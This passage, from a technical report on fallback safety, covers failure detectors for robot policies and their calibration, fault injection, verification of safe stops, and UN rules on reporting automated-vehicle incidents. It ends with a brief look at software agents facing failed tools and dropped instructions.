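A score becomes an alarm only when someone chooses a threshold. *Conformal calibration* sets it from *n* successful runs that the detector hasn't trained on. Let *M*ᵢ be the highest score during run *i*, and let *α* be the acceptable chance of a false alarm during a successful run. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest of the *n* maxima, where

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

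and the brackets mean rounding up. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands above the threshold is therefore at most *α*. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is.

With 19 runs and *α* = 0.05, *k* is 19, so the threshold is the highest score from any run. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses this setting. A 5% bound needs at least 19 runs. With ten runs, *k* would be 11, which is more than the number of scores, and setting the threshold at the highest score would limit false alarms only to one in 11, or about 9%.

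The bound also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 19 runs, about one calibration in seven would produce a detector with a long-run false-alarm rate above 10%. Some teams use a simpler percentile without the *n* + 1 correction. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) does this and therefore treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

Scores often rise and fall during a normal task, for example when a gripper touches an object, so many detectors use a threshold that changes with time. It would be a mistake to allow a 5% false-alarm rate separately at each moment. Over 100 independent moments, 99% of successful runs would then trigger at least one alarm. Park and colleagues instead use a band,

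*ζ*ₜ = *μ*ₜ + *hσ*ₜ,

where *μ*ₜ is the average score of successful runs at time *t* and *σ*ₜ is their typical spread. They choose a single multiplier *h* from the largest scaled deviation in each calibration run, which covers the run as a whole.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for one of its detectors on OpenVLA. Separate thresholds moved the average alarm from 45% to 15% of the way through a failed run, counting a missed failure as 100%, but reduced balanced accuracy from 74% to 62%.

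Conformal calibration gives no guarantee about missed failures, because it uses no failed runs. A detector that scored each run at random would still meet the 5% bound on false alarms but catch only about 5% of failures. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, notes that a guarantee about detecting failures would require failed runs too. Those runs would also have to resemble future failures, which is hard to ensure when the concern is an unforeseen event.

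The guarantee about false alarms weakens when conditions change, because it assumes that new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states that its guarantee covers only successful runs under familiar conditions, which excludes the changed conditions the monitor is meant to detect.

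In one of Agia's simulated experiments, two robots closed a box. They still succeeded in 41% of runs when the box had unfamiliar dimensions. Three detectors that measured the similarity of camera images flagged at most 5% of successful runs with familiar boxes, but every successful run with unfamiliar ones. The detectors had correctly detected the new boxes, but that was little help in deciding whether to stop the robots.

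### Detectors that need only successful runs

Agia's own monitor, Sentinel, looks for erratic behaviour and lack of progress separately. The detector for erratic behaviour, called STAC, uses the fact that many robots plan several steps, carry out the first few and then plan again. Successive plans overlap, and in normal operation they should roughly agree. At each step STAC samples many plans, measures the statistical distance *D* between the old and new plans for the same future moments, and adds the distances up:

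*η*ₜ = Σ *D*(old plan, new plan).

In the box task, STAC caught 99% of failures and raised no alarm in 94% of successful runs. But it can miss a robot that is confidently doing the wrong thing, because the robot's plans stay consistent. STAC caught only 44% of such failures in simulation.

Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the robot is making progress. The combination caught 93% of those failures but raised false alarms in a further 7% of successful runs. With single images instead of video, the model flagged every successful run of the box task.

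Agia tested the detectors on ten failed and ten successful runs of a real robot pushing a chair. STAC caught eight failures, the vision-language model caught nine, and together they caught all ten with one false alarm. A simpler detector based on the spread of the planned actions caught six. Ten failures are too few to show that detection is near-perfect, because a monitor that catches 74% of failures on average would still catch all ten about one time in 20.

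The method in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also needs no failed runs. Its logpZO score comes from a network that learns to convert random noise into the policy's internal description of a familiar scene. Running the network backwards turns a new scene into noise, and the scene is suspicious if that noise is unusually large. The score did best among the candidates tested in that paper, but it has been less consistent in other teams' comparisons. Park and colleagues, who also gave it failed runs, measured a balanced accuracy of 66% on OpenVLA's familiar tasks and 55% on new ones. On a real robot in a toy kitchen, it reached 90% and 84%.

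Römer and colleagues' system, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the input is unfamiliar and the planned actions also have high entropy. It sums its scores for unfamiliarity and entropy separately over a short window of recent steps, so that a single odd image doesn't trigger an alarm. They compared FIPER with four earlier detectors on three simulated and two real tasks, including stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel. Its average balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC.

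That figure hides a difficult choice between missed failures and false alarms:

| When FIPER raises an alarm | Failures caught | Successful runs left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores exceed a separate threshold for each moment | 91% | 65% |
| Both scores exceed a conformal band | 72% | 84% |
| Either score exceeds a conformal band | 98% | 18% |

Römer and colleagues use the first setting for their main results because it gives the best balance of accuracy and speed. That setting interrupts about one successful run in three, and the conformal guarantee doesn't cover it. With the conformal band, 16% of successful runs had false alarms, although the nominal limits ranged from 1% to 10%. The unfamiliar objects and layouts in the tests probably explain much of the difference. The team chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results on these same tasks, so all the figures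 may be somewhat optimistic.

If the system raises an alarm only when both scores indicate a change, each score's limit on false alarms still holds, because the combined alarm can't go off more often than either one alone. If either score is enough to raise the alarm, the limit can double. Liu and colleagues point out that two detectors with a 5% limit each have a combined limit of 10%.

### Detectors that learn from failures

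A detector can also train on failed runs, but usually nobody has marked the moment when each failure began. An earlier detector called SAFE labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the many normal actions at the start. Hide-and-Seek, Park and colleagues' system, uses the same run-level labels but compares only the most suspicious moment in each run. For a failed run *f* and a successful run *s*, it minimises

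*L* = max(0, *m* − max *s*ₜ⁽ᶠ⁾ + max *s*ₜ⁽ˢ⁾).

Here *s*ₜ is the score at time *t*, and the loss is zero when the failed run's highest score exceeds the successful run's by at least the margin *m*. A second loss trains the detector to keep scores high after their sharpest rise. The detector had a balanced accuracy of 83% on OpenVLA's new tasks, compared with 78% for the better version of SAFE. On a real robot arm with new cube-handling tasks, the figures were 91% and 80%.

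*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tries to make SAFE cope better with changed conditions by adding runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to both the training and the calibration data. This improved detection for every policy tested, in simulation and on a real robot. The method works only to the extent that the added runs resemble the changes the robot later meets, and it doesn't restore the formal guarantee.

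The F1 score can be a misleading measure of failure detection because it gives no direct credit for leaving successful runs alone. It combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On the real robot with the policy π₀, SAFECAST improved SAFE's F1 from 0.41 to 0.54, but a baseline that always raised an alarm scored 0.73. That score implies that about 58% of the runs failed, so most of the baseline's alarms were correct, even though a constant alarm would be useless in practice.

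ReAP, from Liu and colleagues, scores the current camera images for signs of failure. It also predicts how the scene will look after the robot's next planned actions and scores that prediction. The system flags a failure if either part raises an alarm. When the team swapped the planned actions for those from another run, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%, so the predictor was using the plan. On a real robot, the full system reached 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates.

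These systems are hard to rank across papers. On OpenVLA, the same version of SAFE scored 82% on familiar tasks in Park and colleagues' tests and 69% in Liu and colleagues' tests, which used different data splits and alarm settings. New tasks also remain difficult. When Liu and colleagues held three tasks out of training, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 68% and random network distillation's was 66%.

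### Whether alarms come early enough

Even an accurate alarm is of little use if it comes after the damage is done. Agia designed Sentinel to detect failures as they happen, not predict them. Its vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable for a robot that has stalled but far too slow for one about to hit something.

To compare timing, Liu and colleagues had a language model estimate from video when each failure began. The table gives average results for OpenVLA, with times shown as a share of the run's length.

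| Detector | Average alarm time | Failures caught, out of 75 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 7% after the failure began | 23 | 53% |
| SAFE | 5% after | 37 | 69% |
| FIPER | 49% after | 51 | 81% |
| ReAP | 8% before | 61 | 77% |

FIPER was the most accurate but by far the latest. Each failed run lasted 535 steps, so its alarm came about 260 steps after the failure began, while ReAP's came about 43 steps before. If the robot takes 20 steps a second, those gaps are about 13 seconds and two seconds. Park and colleagues found that Hide-and-Seek also gave alarms before the estimated start of failure, by 2% to 8% of the run.

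These leads are averages over only the failures that each detector caught, so they leave out missed failures, and some alarms came later than the average. The estimated starting times are also approximate, which matters when the lead is only a few per cent.

An early average alarm time can be a bad sign. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a detector can look fast by raising an alarm immediately on every run. In Liu and colleagues' tests with π₀, a detector called Diff-DAgger caught 99% of failures and gave the longest average warning, but its balanced accuracy of 53% implies that it also flagged about 93% of successful runs.

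The amount of warning a system needs depends on its fallback. For the warehouse robot in section 5, another half-second of detection time adds 1.5 metres to the switching distance. The newer detectors' computing time is small by comparison, at about 10 milliseconds for ReAP's image detector and about one millisecond for Hide-and-Seek.

It is less clear whether the robots could use the warnings. In ReAP's real-robot tests, the system recorded alarms but let the robot carry on, so the experiment didn't test recovery. In simulation, Park and colleagues had π₀ propose several actions at each step and chose the one with the lowest failure score, which raised its success rate from 83.4% to 87.4%. This helps when one of the proposed actions is good, but not when the whole task has become inappropriate.

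### Unusual inputs, failing policies and lost preconditions

Most of these detectors estimate whether the input is unusual or whether the policy is about to fail at its task, not whether the rule's precondition still holds.

| Situation | Is the input unusual? | Is the policy about to fail at its task? | Has the precondition gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot picks up a cup from a new tablecloth | Yes | No | No |
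| A cup slips from a robot's gripper in a familiar kitchen | No | Yes | No |
| A car follows clear markings into a closed lane | Perhaps not | No, it follows the lane well | Yes |
| A robot fills a cupboard that its owner now wants empty | No | No, it stacks the plates well | Yes |

In the last two cases, a detector trained on past successes and failures may classify the run as smooth and successful. Better calibration wouldn't fix this, because the training labels come from the original task and can't show that the task itself is now wrong.

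A designer can list the preconditions of a learned rule and have the system look for evidence about each one. If a robot's braking distance assumes a dry floor, the system can compare the robot's actual deceleration with the expected value. If a driving policy assumes an open lane, the system can check evidence such as signs, cones and the behaviour of other drivers.

The cumulative-sum test can combine such evidence. Suppose 2% of the cars ahead leave the lane on a given stretch of open motorway, but 60% do so before a closure. Each car that leaves adds ln(0.6/0.02), or 3.4, to the total, and each car that stays subtracts 0.9. With a threshold of 6, two departures in a row trigger the alarm, even if the lane markings still look perfect. On an open road, this would happen by chance about once in every 2,500 cars.

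These figures are invented, and the method has gaps. On an empty road at night there are no other drivers to observe, and drivers may leave a lane to take an exit or pass a slow lorry. The designer also has to think of the precondition beforehand. Unfamiliarity scores can still help catch conditions that nobody listed, but an alarm from one is a reason to look more closely, not proof that the rule has failed.

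### Why an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms

Researchers usually test detectors on a mixture with many failures, because they need enough of them to measure. A robot good enough to sell should fail much less often, and this changes what an alarm means. If *q* is the share of runs that fail, *d* the share of failures the detector catches and *f* the share of successful runs it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are correct is

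*qd* / [*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*].

In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, π₀ failed in 60 of 150 runs. ReAP caught 51 of the failures and wrongly flagged three of the 90 successful runs, so 94% of its alarms were correct. The next table uses the same detection and false-alarm rates but varies how often the robot fails.

| Runs that fail | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 40%, as in the test | 94% |
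| 10% | 74% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% |

The detector catches the same share of failures and wrongly flags the same share of successes in every row. At a failure rate of 1%, 10,000 runs contain 100 failures and 9,900 successes. The detector catches 85 of the failures but also flags 330 of the successes, so about 20% of its alarms are real. As the policy improves and failures become rarer, each alarm is less likely to indicate a real failure.

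A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but it requires a lot of calibration data. If 0.1% of runs fail and the detector catches 85% of those failures, it can flag only about one in 1,200 successful runs for half its alarms to be correct. Conformal calibration would need almost 1,200 successful runs to guarantee that limit, and the stricter threshold would probably miss more failures.

False alarms matter less if the response to them does little harm. By the rule in section 1, a robot should stop at an alarm that is correct 20% of the time if a missed failure is at least four times as harmful as an unnecessary stop. Slowing down or pausing for a second check often does so little harm that many false alarms are acceptable. If a slower detector then confirmed 90% of the correct alarms and 10% of the false ones, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 70% of the confirmed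 alarms would be correct. Two detectors that use the same camera would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

Sending every alarm to a person takes much more work. At ReAP's measured rate, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each perform 200 tasks a day would produce more than 6,000 false alarms daily. Remote staff would face a backlog like Waymo's during the San Francisco blackout, and after hundreds of false alarms they might approve the next request without looking closely.

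## How can fallback behaviour be tested and proved?

The whole fallback sequence has to work, from the loss of the cue until the vehicle drives on or is removed, so the detector's accuracy is only part of the evidence. Cues vanish too rarely in ordinary driving for mileage alone to test the sequence.

### Why ordinary mileage says little

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million kilometres, and once every 500,000 km a car loses its position fix for long enough to need a fallback. The fleet has tested that fallback only 20 times. If the fallback failed half the time, it would add one incident per million kilometres, which could easily go unnoticed in the fleet's overall record. Engineers need to know how likely the fallback is to fail *given that the cue has gone*, and only those 20 losses provide evidence about that.

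The *rule of three* shows how much a clean record can establish. If a fallback fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the fallback's failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 20 trials, the bound is about 14%. If the cue vanished only 20 times in 10 million kilometres, a perfect record over that distance is compatible with a fallback that fails one time in seven.

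| Upper bound wanted | Losses needed, with no failures | Distance at one loss per 500,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 15 million km |
| 1% | 300 | 150 million km |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1.5 billion km |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the fleet would then need about 470 losses to reach 1%.

The AESOP drone planner in section 5 reached its chosen recovery region in all 500 simulated scenarios, so by the same rule the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.6%. This bound applies only to scenarios generated in the same way and with the same limit on the language model's delay.

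The trials have to be independent. Suppose a company runs 300 tests at ten intersections, 30 at each, and the result depends entirely on the intersection. The company then effectively has only ten trials, and its upper bound on the failure rate is about 26% instead of 1%. A software update can also make old trials less relevant, because the new version may respond differently to the same missing cue.

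### Three ways a lost cue can lead to harm

A system can detect the loss and run its fallback, which may still cause harm. It can miss the loss and carry on. It can also raise a false alarm and run a fallback that nobody needed. The total expected harm is the sum over these paths:

*R* = *L* · *d* · *h*₁ + *L* · (1 − *d*) · *h*₂ + *F* · *h*₃.

Here *L* is the number of losses per million kilometres, *d* is the share of losses that the system detects, and *F* is the number of false alarms per million kilometres. The expected harm is *h*₁ for each detected loss, *h*₂ for each missed loss and *h*₃ for each false alarm. The harm *h*₁ includes the ordinary risk of a fallback that works and the chance that it fails.

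In this invented example, a fleet has ten cue losses per million kilometres, detects 95% of them and has five false alarms. A detected loss causes 50 units of harm, a missed one 2,000 and a false alarm 40. The other rows change some of these values.

| Assumptions | Detected losses | Missed losses | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 475 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,675 |
| A more sensitive monitor detects 99.5% but raises 100 false alarms | 498 | 100 | 4,000 | 4,598 |
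| The same sensitive monitor, but a false alarm only slows the car briefly (1 unit) | 498 | 100 | 100 | 698 |
| The starting monitor, but each real fallback leaves the car in a motorway lane for two hours (610 units) | 5,795 | 1,000 | 200 | 6,995 |

With the starting values, missed losses cause the most harm. A more sensitive monitor almost eliminates them, but its extra false alarms nearly triple the total harm. The same monitor is a large improvement if the car first slows down and checks again. In the last row, most of the harm comes from fallbacks that started correctly, so a better detector would hardly help.

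The paths for false alarms, missed losses and detected losses each need different evidence. Ordinary driving is a good test for false alarms, since they happen when nothing is wrong. If a fleet drives a million kilometres without one, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about three per million kilometres. To measure missed losses, engineers have to create losses and check whether the monitor detects them unprompted. A test in which someone tells the car to begin its fallback covers only part of the path for detected losses.

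### Creating the fault on purpose

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a fault to see how the system responds. Engineers can do this in simulation, on a test track or on a real vehicle with a safety driver. It can produce 300 cue losses in days, whereas waiting for them to occur naturally would take 150 million kilometres of driving.

| Kind of loss | What to inject | Example |
|---|---|---|
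| Absent cue | Remove the signal | Disconnect a camera or a radio link |
| Stale cue | Freeze the signal | Repeat the last position, with an old timestamp or a new one |
| Wrong value | Corrupt the signal | Shift the position by a few centimetres at each reading |
| Changed meaning | Change the scene and leave the signals alone | Close a lane with cones but keep its markings |

The last kind is the hardest to automate. A program can freeze a camera image by changing one line of data, but someone has to build a believable road closure to change what a lane marking means. A test programme that only interferes with signals would therefore have missed the fault behind Waymo's freeway recalls.

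The timing of the loss also matters, because a car that loses its cameras on a straight, empty road has an easier task than one halfway through a left turn. Some tests should inject a second fault during the fallback, for instance by disabling the radar while the car is moving to the shoulder.

Tests also need to vary how long the loss lasts. If a monitor waits 0.3 seconds before raising an alarm, engineers should try losses slightly shorter and longer than that, as well as permanent ones. It is also useful to test a signal that returns halfway through the fallback manoeuvre, because the system may resume normal driving too soon.

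With ten signals, three ways to disturb each, five start times and four durations, there are 600 possible single-fault tests for one road scene. Disturbing two signals at the same time and for the same duration adds 8,100 more. Engineers can't run all of these in every scene, so they should start with faults that share a cause. For example, a power cut can turn off traffic lights and disrupt mobile networks together, as reports from San Francisco suggested, so a test should remove both.

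A computer can also search for the most dangerous combinations. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues used a statistical model of the driving system to predict which faults would cause trouble, then injected those in simulation. On driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu, their method found 561 safety-critical faults in under four hours, while random injection over several weeks found none.

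That result supports using targeted searches to find weaknesses, but they can't provide a failure rate. The share of trials that fail is far higher than on the road if engineers choose the worst cases, and far lower if they choose cases they expect to pass. The rule of three applies only when they draw the trials at random from the cue losses the vehicle is likely to meet. A good test programme includes both targeted searches and random trials, and keeps their results separate.

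The camera-loss benchmark from Jiang and colleagues, described in section 6, is a recent example of fault injection in robots. The policy has already succeeded in the same scene with working cameras, so a failure in the rerun is probably due to the missing images. As a safety test, however, the benchmark is limited because it doesn't cover frozen images and scores only task completion. To test a fallback, engineers would need to distinguish at least three outcomes: the robot finishes safely, gives up safely or causes harm.

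Fault injection is also harder when a single AI model does the whole driving task. In a system with separate parts, engineers can corrupt the list of detected objects and watch how the planner responds. An *end-to-end* model may have no such list. Japan raised related concerns in a paper of October 2026. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the paper mentions that the model's decisions are hard to inspect, its behaviour is hard to reproduce and the cause of an accident is hard to find. Engineers can still disturb the model's inputs, but if the model passes the test, they learn less about why.

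### Proving that a safe stop is always available

Tests cover only the situations that someone tries. *Formal verification* proves mathematically that a system keeps a property in every situation that meets stated assumptions. A well-known example for cars is *fail-safe trajectory planning*, which Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) described in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*.

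The car always keeps a complete plan for stopping safely, and it starts a new piece of driving only if another safe stop will be available at the end of it. In each planning cycle:

1. The ordinary planner proposes the next short piece of the route.
2. The verifier works out every place that other road users could legally reach over the coming seconds.
3. It looks for a *fail-safe trajectory*, a path that begins where the proposed piece ends and brings the car to a safe state, such as a standstill.
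4. If neither the proposed piece nor the fail-safe trajectory touches any of those places, the car drives the proposed piece.
5. If the check fails or takes too long, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory it verified in the previous cycle.

Let *E*(*t*) be the space the car would occupy at time *t*, first on the proposed piece and then on the fail-safe trajectory. Let *O*(*t*) be all the space that others could legally occupy at that time. The check is

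*E*(*t*) ∩ *O*(*t*) = ∅ for every *t* until the car is in the safe state.

The proof is by induction. The car starts with a verified stop. If it has one at the start of a cycle, it either passes the check and has another at the end, or fails the check and uses the one it has. The car therefore stays safe from one cycle to the next even if the ordinary planner is unreliable, as a Simplex system's advanced controller can be. Pek and colleagues tested this with a planner that ignored other traffic. In critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic, the car still followed only safe trajectories.

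Suppose a car follows another at 15 metres per second. It can guarantee braking at 6 metres per second squared, and it assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8. The proposed piece lasts half a second, and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to act. The gap it needs is

15 × 0.7 + 15²/(2 × 6) − 15²/(2 × 8) ≈ 15.2 metres.

With less room than that, the verifier rejects the plan, and the car begins the stop it already has.

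Even if the verifier works correctly, its proof holds on the road only if these numbers are right. If the road is slippery and the car can brake at only 5, it hits the car ahead at about 22 km/h. If its brakes work perfectly but the car ahead runs into a stationary lorry and stops dead, it hits that car at about 47 km/h.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Other road users obey the traffic rules and the limits set for their acceleration | A driver runs a red light, or a crash stops the car ahead instantly |
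| The car detects everyone who could matter, or allows for people it can't see | A camera freezes, or someone is under the car |
| The car can brake and steer at least as well as the model predicts | The road is icy or a tyre bursts |
| The car applies the right traffic rules | A police officer or a road crew has changed them |

Losing a cue tends to break the assumptions about sensing and traffic rules that verification depends on. A verifier built on the assumption that nobody walks in a motorway lane may approve a path through a closed lane where people could be walking. The Cruise car's pull-over in 2023 would probably also have passed a check if the check, like the car, had wrongly treated the road as empty.

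The guarantee from Pek and colleagues is also limited to *legal safety*, which means that the car doesn't cause an accident as long as others follow the rules. It doesn't cover a collision in which a driver follows too closely and hits the stopped car from behind, because that driver is breaking a rule. Yet Brettin and colleagues found that sudden braking is dangerous because of such collisions. An engineer can include the traffic behind in the check, but some stops will then no longer count as safe, and the car will have to drive more cautiously.

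*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies a related method to language models. A language model ranks possible driving actions, such as changing lane or slowing down. A program combines each action with formal traffic rules, calculates which positions the car could reach, and removes the unsafe actions. The language model can therefore suggest something dangerous without the car doing it. But the calculation needs accurate information about the road and traffic, so this successor still depends on sensing, as the earlier method did.

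The proof covers more traffic situations than anyone could test one by one, but only if its assumptions hold. Fault injection can show how often losing a cue makes those assumptions false, and whether the car detects this in time.

### What regulators test

The ISO standard for minimal risk manoeuvres contains test procedures for a straight stop and an in-lane stop by light vehicles at levels 3 to 5. Engineers can use them to check whether a car brakes and holds its lane as required. Because the standard doesn't cover detection, the tests don't show whether a system misses losses or raises false alarms. Even when a system detects a loss, they give little information about how long the car will be stationary or who might hit it. The standard also leaves requirements for robust system design to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

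The UN rules approved in June 2026 take a broader approach. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the World Forum in March that the drafts relied more on a manufacturer's safety management, safety case and reports from the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Authorities can assess the evidence and may require demonstrations, audits or more tests.

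A manufacturer might claim that its car detects a lost position fix within a second and leaves the motorway at the next exit. The argument would divide the risk into the three paths above. The evidence could include randomly drawn fault-injection trials, a proof that a safe stop is always available and a count of false alarms in ordinary driving. A reviewer could then see that the claim fails if, for example, all the trials removed the signal and none froze it.

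Much of this evidence will come from simulation. UN News reports that the rules require test environments, including virtual ones, to meet strict credibility criteria. For fault injection, the simulated fault has to behave like the real one. If a real camera smears its image for two seconds before it fails, a simulator that just turns the image black makes the loss too easy to detect. Manufacturers can check the simulation by repeating a sample of its faults on a track.

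A safety case can cover designs that the writers of a fixed test could not have anticipated, but it doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, complained that the draft global regulation gave no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. It also found no objective way to measure the required level of a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, also asked how regulators would measure that level in practice.

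The Alliance and Consumer Reports disagree about who should check the evidence. The Alliance argues that outside testers may lack the technical capacity to assess a system across complex situations, and that rules about a company's internal processes don't set a minimum level of safety. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise". The disagreement matters most in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The Alliance is probably right that an outsider can't repeat every test, but an outsider can choose which faults to test, so that a manufacturer can't prepare only for the cases it has picked.

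An authority could set a numerical target by listing the important cues for each ODD and requiring, for instance, 300 independent, randomly drawn losses of each one without a serious failure. This would establish only a 1% upper bound on the rate of serious failure for each cue, but everyone would know what counted as passing.

Some of the draft's requirements are specific enough to test. One requires the car to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs it to move. The Cruise car would have failed a test of this rule staged with a dummy. The Alliance objects that in some places the nearest agent may be far away, so the rule could leave a car blocking a rural road for hours.

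According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper of September 2026 found that some requirements in UN Regulation No. 185 have no specific provisions for assessing them, and some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement. It raised the question of whether to keep the assessment section, align it with the requirements or remove parts of it.

### When a car stops in an unsafe place

Testing before approval can't anticipate every lost cue, so the UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor and report what happens on the road. According to Consumer Reports, the draft has three levels of reporting: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends.

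One reportable event in the draft is a car's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. In April 2026, SAE pointed out that this item required no report if the car reached the condition but stopped in an unsafe place, or if it came into conflict with other traffic during the manoeuvre. GlobalAutoRegs records that SAE gave this as its reason for rewording the item, so SAE may have been describing the limits of the reporting duty rather than asking for a wider one.

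The final text still seems to lack a duty to report unsafe stops. The GlobalAutoRegs summary of changes between the April draft and the June version covers numbering, wording, fallback requirements and data recording, but mentions no such duty. In July, a group working on the official guidance proposed removing the guidance's provisions on the chosen stop location, and agreed to return in the next phase to cases where that location might have contributed to a collision (GlobalAutoRegs).

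The same proposal added an example of a reportable failure, in which the car doesn't go to a safe state in the way its manufacturer described in the safety case. The standard is therefore the manufacturer's own document. If it allows the car to stop in a motorway lane, stopping there isn't reportable under this item.

Other items would still catch some unsafe stops:

| What happens | Possible reason for a report |
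|---|---|
| A lorry hits the stopped car and injures someone | A critical occurrence |
| The car stops where its safety case says it should not | Failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, under the July proposal |
| Cars repeatedly stop in ways that break a driving requirement | Repeated failure to meet driving requirements |
| The car stops because its link to remote staff fails | A safety-relevant communication issue |
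| The car stops in a live lane as designed, and a lorry swerves around it | No clear reason |

The entry for collisions comes from a proposal on GlobalAutoRegs that describes them as reportable under the criterion for critical occurrences. One summary of proposed guidance on the same site lists repeated failures, and another lists interrupted remote interaction. An authority might apply the item on repeated failures to an event like the San Francisco blackout, because the draft required cars to avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic and to respond properly to emergency vehicles. But a single near miss behind a stopped car could easily go unreported, although such a warning would help a manufacturer prevent the next collision.

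The thresholds for reporting injuries and damage are also in dispute. The Alliance thinks the draft's injury threshold, based on medical attention, is too broad because it might include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. It also says minor sensor damage can make an automated car undrivable, so a tow-away may not indicate a serious crash. A tow-away is still useful evidence about a fallback, even after a gentle stop, because it means the car couldn't recover by itself and may have blocked the road for a long time.

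### Counting fallbacks as well as failures

Even complete reports of failures wouldn't give a failure rate, as with Waymo's closed-lane incidents in section 3. Consumer Reports wants crash reports to state whether the car had left its ODD, suffered a system failure, asked a person to take over, started a minimal risk manoeuvre or used remote help. It also wants the distance driven to be reported, because crash counts mean little without it. Distance is the right denominator for a crash rate, but calculating a fallback's failure rate requires the total number of fallbacks, including those that worked.

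Manufacturers could report the number of fallbacks by cause, stopping place and time to recovery. California already collects some of this. The DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* has companies record the causes of each system failure with numbered codes, including software, hardware, construction and loss of communication. Companies enter every code that applies, so a report can show that a lost connection and construction occurred together. But no code distinguishes a frozen signal from a missing one, and a car that fails to detect a closure may not log a failure.

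The UN guidance is less helpful on remote assistance. Reports are supposed to cover cases where a car needed remote interaction to get through a situation, but according to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal accepted in 2026 left that item without any guidance. Companies may therefore count these cases differently. One might report every remote confirmation at a dark signal, while another might report only the cases where a person suggested a new path.

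Recorded data may also miss the start of the problem. The May 2026 amendments to the global regulation set the recording interval for images at seven seconds before to seven seconds after an event (GlobalAutoRegs). If a lorry hits a stopped car ten minutes after the car's camera froze, those images won't show the freeze. An investigator would need a separate record of when the car lost the cue, when it raised an alarm and why it stopped where it did.

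Near misses could provide more evidence than collisions, because they are more common. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on warning signs that might help identify them, using American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Judged by distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash ranks as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Judged by the time left before a collision, it does so about 83% of the time (GlobalAutoRegs). Regulators could apply similar measures to the vehicle *behind* a car that is stopping, which would capture the conflicts that SAE said went unreported. The measures would first need testing on fallbacks, since they may perform differently when a car stops for no visible reason.

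The Commission has also proposed emergency recovery plans for failures across a fleet, measurable criteria for reportable events and a clear path from reports to corrective action. Britain wants to fix the definition of a critical occurrence, which it considers logically inconsistent, and to add provisions for reactivating a system after a fault clears (GlobalAutoRegs). The working group that will consider these changes is due to first meet on 7 December 2026 and to deliver its drafts by January 2029.

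## What do software agents do when an instruction, a tool or an assumption fails?

A *software agent* is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, running code or acting on websites. Almost everything it acts on reaches it as text, called its *context*, which includes the user's request, standing instructions and tool results. Any part of the context can vanish or turn out to be false, often with no visible sign.

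| What fails | Example | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | A search of a customer database finds nothing because the connection has dropped | An empty list, as if there were no customers |
| A file or permission | Someone withdraws the agent's access to a folder while it is reorganising the files | Usually an explicit refusal |
| A standing instruction | "Ask before deleting" drops out when software shortens a long conversation | Nothing |
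| A statement about the environment | The prompt describes a test copy, but commands reach the live system | The false statement, and perhaps evidence against it |

A refusal is easy to notice, but an empty result is harder to interpret because a working tool can return one too. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) describes two days of small, informal tests with Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. CNN's site returned an error code to the agent but a normal page to an ordinary request. The agent got a blank page from Booking.com, although a direct request showed that the site's firewall had sent a bot check. An agent comparing hotels could mistake that blank page for a lack of rooms.

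When an instruction, a tool or an assumption fails, an agent can miss the failure, notice it and improvise, or stop partway through a job and leave damage behind.

### Four security tests that reached real systems

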